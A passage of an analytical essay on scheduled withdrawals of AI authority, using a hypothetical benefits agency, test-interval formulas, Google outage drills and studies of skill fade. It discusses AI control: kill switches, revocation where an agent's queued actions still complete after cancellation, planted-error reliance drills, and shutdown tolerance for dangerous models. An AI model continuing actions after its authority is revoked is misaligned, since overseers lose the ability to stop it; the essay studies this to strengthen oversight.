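# Designing scheduled withdrawals of AI authority: frequency, scope and rotation

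## What a scheduled withdrawal is and what it can reveal

A scheduled withdrawal is a planned period in which an institution removes an AI system's power to decide or act while continuing its real work. The institution does this to learn whether it can still manage without the AI. Many organisations rehearse for power cuts and network failures with a similar aim. The main difference with AI is what has to take over, which is often people who used to do the work, or who joined after the AI arrived and never did it.

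An AI system's delegated authority is the power to decide or act that an institution has given it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, Google DeepMind, 2026) defines delegation as a sequence of decisions about who does which task that also transfers authority, responsibility and accountability. An AI that drafts letters for an official has a task, but it has authority only if the letters can go out without the official's signature. Revocation takes that authority back. According to *Delegation Rights* (2026), a work on AI agents that act for people inside their accounts, revocation must disable the agent's credentials and stop its pending actions while leaving the account working. A scheduled withdrawal is a revocation with a set date for returning the authority. Until then, the institution relies on a fallback, which can be people, simpler software, another AI system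 or an orderly stop of the service.

A hypothetical benefits agency has given an AI eight functions, or separable tasks: sorting applications, deciding eligibility, scheduling payments, flagging fraud, writing letters, summarising appeals, answering calls and rostering staff. The agency has 200 caseworkers and 250 working days a year. It receives 2,000 new claims a day and must by law decide each one within 15 working days. With the AI, it can decide up to 2,500 claims a day. The caseworkers alone can decide 1,400, or seven each, so each day without the AI leaves 600 claims undecided. A full withdrawal takes all eight functions away from the AI at once. A partial withdrawal takes away only some functions, places or permissions, such as eligibility decisions in one regional office.

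### Exercises that resemble a withdrawal

Institutions often test their plans with a discussion exercise, or tabletop, in which the responsible staff talk through an imagined failure hour by hour. *Proving human fallback before AI runs the system*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a hypothetical example in which a chemical plant switches off the AI that optimises a distillation column. The participants first expect to steady the column by hand within 15 to 30 minutes. Going through the steps, they see that it could take considerably longer, and a junior operator realises that he or she has never run the column without the optimiser. Discussion can reveal such facts with little effort, but it cannot establish the real recovery time, because "considerably longer" is still a guess by people who have not done it.

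A test of the off switch is narrower than a scheduled withdrawal because it shows technicians only whether the AI stops. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes one such switch, the Agent Kill Switch from Salesforce's MuleSoft, which lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account. The benefits agency could confirm at three in the morning that such a switch works and still have nobody to decide the claims that arrive at nine.

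Even this narrower test seems to be rare. In ISACA's *Preview of AI Pulse Poll 2026* (2026), a poll of more than 3,400 people who work in IT audit, security and related fields, 56 percent did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident. Only 12 percent said that their organisation had a documented and regularly tested process for shutting AI down or overriding it. Some of the 56 percent may not be the people who would know, but that explains the low 12 percent figure less well.

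The reliance drill is easier to confuse with a withdrawal, because both interfere with a working AI. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposed the drill, in which investigators secretly put a mistake into the AI's advice, either by hand or by instructing the model to mislead, and watch whether the user rejects it. The nearest existing practice is a company sending fake scam emails to its own staff. In the paper's medical example, an AI drafts doctors' replies to patients, about one draft in a thousand contains a planted error, and the email system can block sending during the drill. Afterwards the investigators check for harm, debrief the doctors and correct those who let the error pass. If a planted error could do damage before anyone stopped it, as in nuclear command and control, the paper allows the drill only in a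 training environment.

A reliance drill leaves the AI in place and tests whether people notice when it is wrong, while a withdrawal removes the AI and tests whether the work still gets done. An institution can pass either test and fail the other. A caseworker may spot a wrongful refusal at once, yet work in an office that cannot get through 2,000 claims a day without the AI. Another may decide claims very well alone but approve whatever the AI recommends. Withdrawals can also help interpret the results of drills. Hunter and colleagues count a person as over-reliant only if that person would have solved the problem better alone. A user who accepts a planted error may have stopped checking or may no longer know the right answer. Telling these apart requires knowing how the user performs unaided, and a withdrawal is one way to measure that.

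### Four kinds of finding

Withdrawing an AI agent's authority may not stop everything the agent has started. *Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026) mentions work that the agent has passed to another agent, actions it has scheduled for later and programs that keep running by themselves. The shutdown may even trigger a task, if a program is set to start one when it stops receiving a regular signal from the agent. Lu is writing about environments for testing AI models, but a payments office has the same problem. If staff switch off payment scheduling on Monday, the payments that the AI queued the week before still go out on Friday.

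Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, show that the usual signs of success can mislead. A controller can receive confirmation of a cancellation, revoke the agent's access token and see its program exit, while a message already in a queue still lets a remote worker complete the transaction. In their software test, a late action like this got through in the runs that relied on cancellation alone and in a run that only retired the authority at its source. It failed in runs where the receiving system also refused anything under the retired authority. The test suite is small (17 cases, which they built themselves), but one such case is enough to show that cancelling a task doesn't always stop it. Besides "stopped" and "still live", their method allows a verdict of "indeterminate" when evidence is missing, and waiting longer can't turn that verdict into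 a success. The agency would do well to adopt that rule.

Sometimes nobody knows the authority exists. In the survey reported in Cloud Security Alliance's *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments*, 68 percent of organisations believed they had strong visibility. Many of the unknown agents kept their permissions and credentials long after their intended use.

A withdrawal may also expose a process that depends on the AI but that nobody has listed. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) notes that dependencies on a system being retired often extend beyond the obvious connections into operating procedures, safety-critical workflows and assumptions about reliability. Suppose that the agency's fraud team draws its weekly worklist from labels that the AI attaches when it sorts applications. An analyst once found the labels useful, and nobody recorded the dependency because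 nobody had decided to create it. If the agency withdraws the sorting function, Monday's list will be empty, with no error message. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams of people and AI agents, requires a registry of every delegation, with its reasons and performance record. That helps, but people can register only the delegations they know about, which is one reason Google plans outages of an internal service. A withdrawal can also reveal a hidden fault, which is a defect in the fallback that nobody notices until someone uses it.

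People may have lost the skill. Frimpong (2026), in *AI Debris*, argues that organisations tend to expect human ability to return by itself once an AI system has gone, and that it does not. The argument is plausible, but his cases do little to prove it. He concedes that any lasting effect of Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool on recruiters is an inference. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, he documents harm to families, lost legitimacy and failed redress, but not lost skill. Heydari (2026), in *Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems*, makes the more careful claim that reassigning a task to a person does not immediately restore the skill it requires.

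Heydari also warns that taking the AI away shows what people can do now, after a history of working with it, not what they could have done had they never used it. If a caseworker who joined after the AI arrived decides three claims on a withdrawal day instead of seven, she may have lost nothing, because she never learned the job. The fallback is four claims short whether she lost the skill or never had it. The remedy differs, though, because she needs training, while a colleague who did the job before the AI arrived would need a refresher.

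A fallback can also have a slow-building gap, a shortfall that is harmless on the first day and grows with time. On day one the agency has 600 undecided claims, which hardly anyone outside it will notice, so the fallback would pass a one-day withdrawal. After ten working days the backlog is 6,000 claims, more than four days' work for all 200 caseworkers. This happens even though every caseworker knows the job, every dependency is on the list and the AI is properly off.

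### The right to switch off and the ability to do it

The agency's director has an undisputed right to switch the AI off on any working day, but she knows that each day without it leaves another 600 people waiting, and that the law limits how long they may wait. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes this position in general terms, as one in which an organisation keeps its legal authority and physical access but finds it increasingly hard to intervene because it has no workable alternative.

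The AI can become harder to withdraw without anyone deciding that it should. According to *HAIF*, organisations under productivity pressure ratchet delegation upward. With the AI, the agency can process 500 more claims a day than it receives, so a budget officer will sooner or later propose leaving some caseworker posts unfilled. Leaving twenty posts empty reduces the number of claims the caseworkers can process without the AI from 1,400 a day to 1,260, but none of the agency's published figures need change while the AI is running. If this continues, the agency may reach the point that *Delegation Rights* describes in legal terms, where delegation without effective revocation begins to resemble a transfer.

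It need not go that way. Sienicki and Sienicki point to independent fallback systems, retained expertise and tested transitions as ways to limit the disruption from an interruption. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) recommends that an organisation be able to promote, demote or fire an AI as it would an employee, and that it keep a plan for doing without it. University of Georgia's *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents* reports a survey of 2,527 senior decision-makers by Sinch, a communications company, which found that 74 percent of enterprises had already rolled back or shut down a customer-facing agent. Sinch is a vendor, so the number deserves some caution. More importantly, a recently installed customer-facing agent is probably among the easier ones to remove, since the people who did the work before may still be employed there. The survey is therefore weak evidence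 about an agency that delegated its eligibility decisions years ago.

The forum post *Proving human fallback before AI runs the system* bluntly asks whether the institution could run for 72 hours without AI, under stress, this week. It calls a fallback "real" only if it has explicit triggers, a known person who can switch the AI off, a drilled procedure and leaders who have watched it work. The 72-hour figure is the author's choice, and at the benefits agency that would be too short for the backlog to cause visible harm.

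### Finding faults and keeping people in practice

An institution may withdraw its AI to find faults or to keep people in practice. To find faults, *Human Resilience in the AI Era* (2025) suggests temporarily removing an AI tool to test whether the workflow continues safely. To keep people in practice, *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026) recommends scheduled unaided practice in clinics and standing rotations in defence and aerospace in which operators work without algorithmic support. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) describes a monthly drill in which clinical staff draw up alternative plans with the AI off, but this scenario is invented, and the other two examples are recommendations rather than results.

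The two purposes call for different designs. One full withdrawal on one day may be enough to expose the fraud team's dependence on the sorting labels, and once the agency knows about it, repeating the test would add little. The same day is almost worthless as practice, because it gives each caseworker only one day in 250. Suppose instead that caseworkers decide one claim in twenty without the AI all year round. This practice share, the part of ordinary work that people do unaided to keep their skill, comes to 100 claims a day, or one for each caseworker every second day. It keeps the skill in use, and if the agency scores those claims, it also gets a running measure of unaided performance, which *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* recommends that organisations treat as an indicator of readiness alongside the state of their equipment. But because the AI never stops, nobody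 learns about the labels or the queued payments, or what happens in an office that receives 2,000 claims a day and completes only 1,400.

### The six settings

The designer of a withdrawal programme sets six things. Frequency is how often withdrawals happen. Scope is how much authority each one removes, from a single permission in one office to all eight functions. Rotation is the rule for choosing which functions the agency withdraws next. Notice is how far in advance each group learns of a withdrawal, and managers may learn weeks before caseworkers do. Duration is how long the AI stays out, unless a stop rule, a condition fixed in advance, ends the withdrawal early. Judging is the choice of who decides whether the agency passed.

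## How often to test for hidden faults

Every withdrawal delays real work and takes up staff time, so the agency wants few of them. But a fault in the fallback stays hidden until someone uses the fallback, and longer gaps between tests make it more likely that this happens in a real emergency. Maintenance engineers have the same problem with smoke alarms and safety valves, which can fail without anyone noticing, and they use a short formula to decide how often to test them.

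### The interval that costs least

Suppose hidden faults arise in the fallback at a rate of λ a year, and the agency tests it every T years and repairs any faults it finds. If λT is small, the chance that a fault appears between tests is about λT. The fault is equally likely to appear at any point in the interval, so it goes unnoticed for T/2 on average. The fallback is therefore broken for a fraction of about λT/2 of the time.

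A broken fallback does harm only when the agency needs it. Let p be the number of times a year that the AI really has to come out, because of a supplier's outage or a court order, for example. Let L be the extra loss if the fallback turns out to be broken on that day. The expected loss is then λTpL/2 a year. If each test costs C, the agency also spends C/T a year on testing, so that

yearly cost = C/T + λTpL/2

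The first term falls as T grows and the second rises. The total is lowest where its derivative, −C/T² + λpL/2, equals zero, which gives

T = √(2C/(λpL))

For the benefits agency, we assume one hidden fault every two years (λ = 0.5), a real need once in five years (p = 0.2), a loss of €50 million and a cost of €200,000 per test. Then 2C is €400,000, λpL is €5 million, and T is √0.08, or about 0.28 years, so the agency should test every 3.4 months. Its fallback will be broken about 7 percent of the time, and its expected cost will be about €1.4 million a year, half for tests and half from losses. Test costs and expected losses are always equal at the cheapest interval, so an agency that spends far more on tests than it expects to lose is testing too often.

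| Interval | Cost of tests per year | Expected loss per year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | €2.40 million | €0.21 million | €2.61 million |
| 3 months | €0.80 million | €0.63 million | €1.43 million |
| 3.4 months | €0.71 million | €0.71 million | €1.41 million |
| 6 months | €0.40 million | €1.25 million | €1.65 million |
| 12 months | €0.20 million | €2.50 million | €2.70 million |

The last row somewhat overstates the loss (the exact figure is €2.1 million), because a fallback that is already broken can't break again. With no tests, a fault would appear after two years on average, and the emergency that reveals it would come another five years later. The agency would lose €50 million about every seven years, or €7.1 million a year, which is much worse than with even a yearly test.

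The interval between tests should grow with the square root of their cost, so a test that costs four times as much should happen half as often. At €800,000 per test, the agency's interval rises from 3.4 months to 6.8. Someone in a budget meeting will probably propose cutting the number of tests in proportion to their price, but the agency would then test only a quarter as often, which is half as often as it should.

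### How exact the inputs need to be

Nobody at the agency knows λ, p or L precisely, but the total cost changes little near its minimum. *Optimum Test Intervals for Online Testing* (Lofgren, Varcolik and Vesely, 1981), written for the US nuclear regulator, showed this for standby components that cannot respond to an emergency during a test. Each test makes the component unavailable for a time τ, and the best interval is T = √(2τ/λ), which has the same form as the agency's formula. For a component that fails once in 10,000 hours and takes ten hours to test, the best interval is 447 hours, but any interval between 287 and 697 hours keeps its unavailability within 10 percent of the minimum. By the same arithmetic, the agency can test at any interval between 2.2 and 5.3 months and keep its total cost within 10 percent of the minimum. It may as well test every quarter, which is easier to schedule.

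Lofgren and colleagues also considered a failure rate that might be about three times higher or lower than the best estimate. The best interval for a four-hour test then ranged from 894 to 2,828 hours, so testing once a year was still too infrequent. If the agency's λ is uncertain by a factor of three, its best interval is between two and six months. If faults arise three times as often as the agency thinks and it still tests every 3.4 months, its combined loss from testing and hidden faults is about 15 percent higher than it would be with the right interval.

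The loss L is harder to estimate, because it depends on an event the agency has never had. The best interval is almost 11 months if L is €5 million and about one month if it is €500 million. A tenfold error in either direction therefore gives a range of intervals that includes nearly every schedule anyone would propose. The agency has one fallback and no history, so it lacks the records of many similar components that nuclear engineers could use.

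An organisation can also set the test interval without estimating L. RCM Handbook's *Failure Finding Intervals*, a guide for maintenance engineers, gives an economic formula with the same four inputs and a simpler one based on U, the share of time the organisation will accept being unprotected. In the notation used here, the simpler formula is T = 2U/λ. An agency that accepts a broken fallback 5 percent of the time, with λ at 0.5, should test every 0.2 years, or 2.4 months. The director still has to choose the 5 percent, but she may find it easier to defend than an estimate of L. In some sectors a regulator fixes the interval, as India's does for its stock exchanges.

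Test results improve the estimate of λ. If two of the first four quarterly tests find a new fault, the rate is probably closer to two a year than to one every two years, and the interval should drop to about 1.7 months. A first year with no new faults is much weaker evidence. With λ at 0.5, the agency would have such a year about 60 percent of the time, so four clean tests are no reason to relax the schedule.

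### Tests that miss faults or cause them

The formula holds if each test finds and repairs every fault and does no damage. *Human error considerations in determining the optimum test interval*, a University of Denver paper on standby safety systems, drops both assumptions by modeling inspectors who may overlook a fault or leave a good system in a bad state.

Suppose each test has a one in four chance of missing a fault. A missed fault lasts until a later test finds it, so the average fault lasts five-sixths of an interval instead of half, and the agency's best interval falls from 3.4 months to about 2.6. This calculation assumes that each test has the same chance of finding the fault, even if earlier tests missed it. But repeating a test that withdraws only the eligibility function will never reveal a fault in how people schedule payments.

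Damage caused by the test itself, however, doesn't change the best interval between tests, provided that its probability doesn't depend on the interval. For example, caseworkers may use temporary accounts during a withdrawal that nobody renews afterwards. If a fault like this follows one test in fifty, the fallback is broken for an extra 2 percent of the time, whether the tests are monthly or yearly, because more frequent tests cause more faults but also find them sooner. At the agency, this adds about €200,000 a year to the expected loss. Lofgren and colleagues also found that the best interval stays the same under this condition. The agency should therefore keep its schedule and check the accounts on the morning after a withdrawal.

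Adding a second fallback would help more. *Shock model*, a Norwegian University of Science and Technology teaching page on hidden failures, gives a formula for systems with several standby units. If the agency also keeps an older rules-based program, and either the program or the caseworkers could keep the agency running in an emergency, both fallbacks are broken about (λT)²/3 of the time. At the 3.4-month interval, that is 0.7 percent instead of 7 percent. But if one fault in ten breaks both fallbacks at once, the figure doubles to 1.4 percent. The page has a separate term for these common causes. An AI system could plausibly be one, because a single change to it can affect every fallback that has to take over from it.

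### Tests after changes to the AI

The formula also requires that faults arrive at a constant rate. This is reasonable for a valve that slowly corrodes, but an AI system changes in steps, and each step can damage the fallback even when it improves the AI. After a model update, the AI may write its case notes in a new form, so a caseworker who picks up a half-finished claim can't tell which documents the AI has already checked. Or it may start handling difficult claims that it used to pass to people, who then stop seeing them. A new delegation or a new program that reads the AI's output can also damage the fallback.

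Software engineers know the general problem. Google's *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering* describes a configuration change that engineers had thought harmless, and advises organisations to test their recovery mechanisms before an emergency. That advice concerns conventional software, and there seems to be no comparable record of how often AI updates break the human fallback. The case for testing after updates therefore rests on a clear mechanism rather than a measured rate.

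If the mechanism is right, the timing of tests matters as much as their number. Suppose the agency's AI receives four evenly spaced updates a year, each with a 10 percent chance of causing a hidden fault. Updates then cause an average of 0.4 hidden faults a year, and all other causes add 0.1. With four tests a year at arbitrary dates, the fallback is broken 6.3 percent of the time. If the agency instead tests one week after each update, faults from updates last only a week, and the fallback is broken 2 percent of the time. The tests still cost €800,000 a year, but the expected loss falls from €625,000 to about €200,000.

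An extra full test after every change would be too expensive. Until it is tested, a change with a 10 percent chance of causing a fault carries an expected loss of €1 million a year (0.1 × 0.2 × €50 million). A €200,000 test is therefore worth adding only if the next scheduled one is more than 0.2 years away, or about 50 working days. If it is sooner, the agency should usually bring it forward instead. A smaller test, such as withdrawing one function in one office for a morning, might cost €10,000. If it would catch the fault, it is worth running whenever the next full test is more than two or three working days away.

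Each new entry in a registry of delegations like the one *HAIF* requires could trigger a test, but scheduled tests are still useful because some changes are never recorded there. Suppliers may update a model without telling their customers, and experienced caseworkers retire or get out of practice without anyone counting this as a change to the AI system. A sensible rule is to test soon after every major known change, and at least every four or five months.

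The formula also multiplies the chance of a fault by the chance of a real need, which assumes that the two are unrelated. That looks doubtful for AI, because a bad update may cause both. For example, an update could make the AI issue wrong decisions, so that the agency must withdraw it, and also leave its notes unreadable to caseworkers that same day. A test a week later would come too late. Where the supplier allows it, the agency should test the fallback with the new version in one office before the other offices receive it.

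### Google's planned outages

Google arrived at a quarterly schedule by a different route. Its internal service Chubby lets programs running on many machines agree which of them is in charge and find small shared files. The global version of Chubby has five copies in widely separated places and is almost always available. Burrows (2006) reported in *The Chubby lock service for loosely-coupled distributed systems* that developers tended to treat Chubby as though it never failed. One team had built a system of hundreds of machines that began recovery procedures lasting tens of minutes whenever Chubby switched to a new master copy. In the installation for which he gives figures, the latest such switch took 14 seconds. He added that the switching code, which ran far less often than the rest, had produced many bugs, as one would expect of a fallback.

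At that time Google relied on milder remedies. Its engineers reviewed how each team planned to use Chubby, supplied software that shielded programs from short outages, and after each outage looked for ways to make other systems less sensitive to the next one. Burrows admitted that the early reviews were not thorough enough and that developers often could not predict how use of their own services would grow.

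Google later began to take its global Chubby service down on purpose. Each service has a published availability target, which implies some allowed downtime. A target of 99.9 percent, for example, allows about two hours in a quarter. If real failures have not brought Chubby below its target by the end of a quarter, the team causes a controlled outage. The engineer Marc Alvidrez describes this rule in a sidebar in Google's *Service Level Objectives*, a chapter of *Site Reliability Engineering* (Murphy, Beyer and colleagues, 2016). The chapter's general advice to service owners is "Don't overachieve", because users build on the performance they get rather than what they were promised.

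The main benefit of frequent testing is that it exposes dependencies while they are new. If teams add one unsafe dependency a month and Chubby fails once in three years, a single failure can hit 36 of them at once, some added by people who have since left. With a planned outage every quarter, each one hits at most about three, and whoever added them probably remembers why. Other services have also had less time to build on them. The alternative is to discover a dependency when somebody else's service fails, which tends to be damaging. *Issue #490* of SRE Weekly, a newsletter for reliability engineers, reports that Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, redesigned a storage service to remove its dependence on an outside cloud after a Google Cloud outage badly affected the company.

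According to *Embracing Risk*, another chapter of the book, Google usually sets its availability targets by the quarter, and its planned outages follow that period rather than the square-root formula. The agency's formula also gives roughly a quarter, but that is a coincidence of the chosen numbers. Unlike the formula, the Chubby rule lets a real failure take the place of a planned one. If a supplier's outage removes the agency's AI for a whole day in February and the caseworkers cope, the agency has had its test and can count the next interval from that day. But the failure has to last long enough to matter. Burrows counted 61 Chubby outages in a sample of installations, of which 52 lasted less than 30 seconds, and outages that short barely affected most applications.

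A second Google programme is closer to what an agency would do. Ross and Rensin (2017), in *SLOs, SLIs, SLAs, oh my*, describe servers that Google's teams used to make experimental services reachable from outside the company. The servers were for testing only, and could be down for 48 hours before the support team had to consider repairing them. They were rarely down, so some of the experimental services that ran through them gradually became critical. When the servers finally failed for a few hours, the outage caused widespread consternation.

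The owners now block the servers every three months. They send out a warning, then cut off every service except a few on an exempt list. The block lasts several hours, but they can quickly reverse it if a major problem appears. Afterwards they have a list of the services that were using the servers improperly, and they help the owners of those services move them elsewhere. Quick reversal also favours more frequent tests. If the agency can return authority to its AI within minutes, a withdrawal that goes badly causes smaller losses, and if that cuts the average loss per test to a quarter of what it was, the best interval between tests halves.

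The exempt list is the weak point because any service on it may also have become dependent on the servers, and the exercise will never reveal it. A benefits agency would be tempted to exempt its most important function every time. There is also little evidence of how well either programme works, since neither account reports how many dependencies were found or failures avoided. The Chubby account is about ten years old, and Google has since published a completely rewritten second edition of *Site Reliability Engineering*, so the rule may have changed. Still, a company that depends heavily on its own reliability chose to break working services on a schedule after trying reviews and advice first, which is some evidence in favour of the practice.

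### One day off in seven

An institution that wanted to test far more often than once a quarter would need to know how much downtime it could tolerate. AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt considers this for the most powerful systems in *One “9” of uptime reliability for dangerously powerful AIs might suffice*. Engineers describe availability by counting nines, so 90 percent is one nine and 99.9 percent is three. AI companies currently aim for more than 99.9 percent when they sell access to their best models. If dangerous models had to meet that standard, the people monitoring them could hardly ever stop one on suspicion, because nearly every false alarm would use up the permitted downtime.

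Greenblatt replies that research can be delayed. If an AI that does research took one randomly chosen day off each week, it would lose not much more than a seventh of its output, and probably somewhat less, since people can partly work around the gap. A day off is 24 hours of downtime a week, which is more than the 16.8 hours that the availability table in *Site Reliability Engineering* allows for even "one nine", or 90 percent availability. A company that can tolerate that much downtime could stop its AIs for a few hours or a day after an alarm, suspend some uses in unexpected conditions, and run shutdown drills to find uses that nobody knew would fail dangerously.

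The weekly day off illustrates how much downtime delays work and is not a proposed schedule. Greenblatt's figure is a judgement rather than a measurement, but it is plausible for research, where a lost day usually delays the work by about a day. It is less certain that a company would accept this delay. Working six days in seven turns a twelve-month project into a fourteen-month one, and a company that fears a competitor may consider two months a long delay.

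The square-root formula shows how large the loss from a failed shutdown must be to justify such a schedule purely as a test. If a day off loses 1/365 of a year's output, weekly tests minimize the total expected loss when λpL is about 15 years of output. With one hidden fault a year and a one-in-ten chance each year of really needing to shut the AI down, the loss from a failed shutdown would have to equal 150 years of the company's research. That threshold will seem low to someone who thinks a failed shutdown could end in catastrophe, but someone who expects only a week of disruption will test much less often.

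Greenblatt limits the argument to the most important and dangerous uses, such as research and development. A commenter on the post adds that ordinary AI tools should probably aim for 99.99% or 99.999% uptime, because a short outage can hold up a lot of valuable work. Even the lower target allows only about 53 minutes of downtime a year, so withdrawing the AI for a day would miss it if the service stops whenever the AI does.

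Some of the benefits agency's work could tolerate Greenblatt's schedule even though it isn't research. With the AI off one day a week, the agency could decide 11,400 claims a week (four days at 2,500 and one at 1,400) and would receive 10,000. It would clear the backlog from each day off within two days, so eligibility decisions could tolerate the schedule quite well. If the agency could decide only 2,100 claims a day with the AI on, the backlog would grow by 200 claims every week and the schedule would not work. Greenblatt's argument therefore applies only where the work can wait and there is enough spare capacity to catch up. Payment scheduling can't wait, because catching up later in the week doesn't help a claimant whose rent is due today.

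Some services can't tolerate any interruption. *The Calculus of Service Availability* (Treynor, Dahlin and colleagues, 2017) names anti-lock brakes and pacemakers as exceptions to its advice against chasing the last fraction of a percent of availability. That alone doesn't mean they need fewer tests. The formula depends on the ratio of C to L, so if a service's urgency makes both the test and the real failure ten times as harmful, the best interval stays the same.

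Live withdrawal stops making sense when finding a fault in a test does nearly as much harm as finding it in an emergency. Without tests, the agency loses €50 million about every seven years. With constant tests, it would find a fault every two years, so even if the tests were otherwise free, they would be worthwhile only if each discovery cost less than two-sevenths of that €50 million, about €14 million. An agency that can switch its AI back on within minutes should lose far less than that. With a pacemaker, the test would do the same harm as the failure, so engineers have to test the backup on a bench.

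## How much regular practice keeps people able to take over

A test every few months can find a hidden fault, but it gives people almost no practice. If the agency withdraws the AI for two full days a year, each caseworker works without it 0.8 percent of the time and decides 14 claims. At 10 percent, she works without it for 25 days and decides 175 claims. The difference matters most for unusual cases. If one claim in a hundred involves income from abroad, she has a 13 percent chance of seeing one among 14 claims and an 83 percent chance among 175.

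These figures measure practice in working time. The same percentage of claims would take more time, because a claim takes longer without the AI. One claim in ten is 200 a day, or one for each caseworker. A caseworker completes seven claims a day without the AI, so that one claim takes a seventh of her time, or about 36 days a year. How much practice she needs depends on how fast the skill fades and how fast practice restores it.

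### Why unused skills fade

Process plants needed operators who could take over from automation decades before anyone delegated benefit claims to an AI. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, observed that designers automate what they can and leave the operator to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. By then the operator may not have controlled the plant for months, and something is probably wrong with it. She argued that whoever takes over needs more skill than the average operator.

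Physical skills deteriorate with disuse, especially the finer points of timing, so an expert operator who has only watched for a long time may control the plant like a beginner. An experienced operator can change a setting with few adjustments and bring the process smoothly to its new level, while an inexperienced one makes it swing back and forth around the target. When the process swings under a former expert, he can't easily tell whether the cause is a fault or his own clumsy correction.

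Mental skills fade too. According to Bainbridge, people retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and they acquire it by acting and seeing what happens. If they learn it in a classroom without practical exercises, they probably won't understand or remember much of it. She reported a worry that the operators of her day relied on skills from their years of manual control, which their successors would not have. Caseworkers who joined the agency after the AI arrived are in the same position as those successors.

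Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. Half an hour in an eight-hour shift would be about 6 percent of working time, or 16 days a year. If managers would laugh at this idea, she said, they must provide simulator practice instead. A very primitive simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but learning to react fast requires an accurate one, and no simulator can reproduce faults that nobody knows about. The agency could use closed claims as a simulator. They are cheap and no claimant has to wait, but staff would not practise working out which documents to request, because the file already contains them.

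She based her argument on earlier studies of process operators and did not test how long the manual period should be. She knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. Some of the resistance to practice may therefore come from managers rather than operators.

### Giving a task back for ten minutes

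Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested a short return of control in a flight simulation. Over three 30-minute sessions, participants did a tracking task and managed the fuel while monitoring an engine-status task whose automation sometimes failed. One group took over the engine task for ten minutes in the middle of the second session. In another group, only people whose monitoring had fallen below a set standard took it over. The task stayed automated throughout for the control groups.

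During the first 40 minutes, all the groups were poor at noticing the failures. The two groups that did the task manually for ten minutes detected significantly more failures afterwards, when the task was automated again. Those ten minutes were 11 percent of the 90-minute total, close to the practice share considered above.

The experiment measured how well people watched the automation, not how well they could do the work without it. It also ended 40 minutes after the manual period, so the benefit might have disappeared by the next morning. Hilburn's *Dynamic decision aiding* reports preliminary evidence that switching tasks between people and machines according to workload helps people monitor and keep their manual skills, but this evidence comes mostly from control and monitoring tasks. Casework consists mainly of reading documents and applying rules, so the agency can copy the method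 but has no reason to assume that ten minutes is the right length for its own work.

The group in which people took over only when their monitoring was poor is probably the more useful precedent for an employer. An agency that scores unaided work can give extra practice only to the people whose scores have dropped.

### Skill after the automation has gone

Several studies have measured what people can do once automation is removed. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) uses some of them for a mathematical model. It cites Casner and Schooler (2014) as finding that airline pilots kept their motor skills well, while the mental skills that automation had fully taken over got worse. According to this summary, 38 percent of the pilots failed basic tasks of situational awareness, which means knowing where the aircraft is and what will happen next. A caseworker might likewise still complete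 a form fluently but no longer notice that a document is missing from the file. If so, the agency should not judge readiness to take over by how quickly people get through the routine steps.

Park and colleagues treat a 38 percent failure rate among pilots as a 38 percent loss of capability, reasoning that the pilots had previously mastered the tasks. This is doubtful because, if the pass mark is close to what most pilots can do, a small loss of skill is enough to make many of them fail.

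The medical evidence concerns colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancerous. According to Park and colleagues, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists who had worked with an AI that helped them find adenomas. After 12 weeks, their detection rate without the AI was 21 percent lower than before. A detection rate of 30 percent of examinations, for example, would fall to about 24 percent.

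That study was observational. The patients examined before and after were different people, and any other change in the clinics during those months, such as a busier schedule, would look like an effect of the AI. Comparing the results with those of similar doctors who never received the AI would help to separate its effect from other changes. Even if the AI caused the fall, 12 weeks is a short time for experienced doctors to forget how to recognise an adenoma. They may instead have become used to waiting for the AI to point it out. That habit might disappear after a few days of unaided work, whereas lost skill would take longer to recover. Measuring the same doctors again after a month without the AI would help to show whether habit or lost skill explains the fall.

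Controlled experiments have studied people who are still learning. Park and colleagues cite one by Bastani and colleagues (2025), in which students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 scored 17 percent lower on exams taken without it than students who had not used it. A version that gave hints without direct answers removed the deficit. This is good evidence that AI help can prevent learning, but weaker evidence that people lose what they already know, because the students may never have learned the material.

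Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Proximal State Nudging*, studied 60 learners, mostly university students, in a driving simulator. Half did a racing task and half did a parking task. On the racetrack, each person drove two laps alone, then two practice laps, then two more alone. During the practice laps, one group had full control and another shared it with a computer that supplied 80 percent of the steering, throttle and brake input. A third group used a new method that guides drivers towards the situations where they have most to learn.

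The new method improved unaided lap times about five times as much as ordinary shared control did. Drivers who practised entirely alone improved their lap times even more, but they had more than twice as many collisions during practice, and their driving improved less in smoothness and in similarity to an expert's. In the parking task, the new method's advantage was clearest when drivers started from an angle they had not seen before.

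Each group had only about ten people, the experiment lasted about an hour, and Srivastava and colleagues leave long-term retention to future work. Their results therefore concern how novices learn, and the agency cannot use them to determine how much practice an experienced caseworker needs. But together with the students' results, they suggest that working alongside an AI that does most of the task is poor practice. Hours in which a caseworker approves the AI's decisions should not count towards her practice share.

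### A model of learning and forgetting

The only source here that compares different practice shares is the simulation by Park and colleagues. Their model has two main quantities. H is human capability, from 0 for none to 1 for full competence, and D is the share of tasks that people delegate to AI. Capability changes over time according to

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

The first term represents learning. It is larger when people do more of the tasks themselves (1 − D) and have some skill to build on (H), and it shrinks as they approach full competence (1 − H). The learning rate α sets its speed, and ε, set to 0.01, allows a person with no skill to begin learning. The second term represents forgetting, which occurs at rate β and increases with delegation.

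Delegation changes according to

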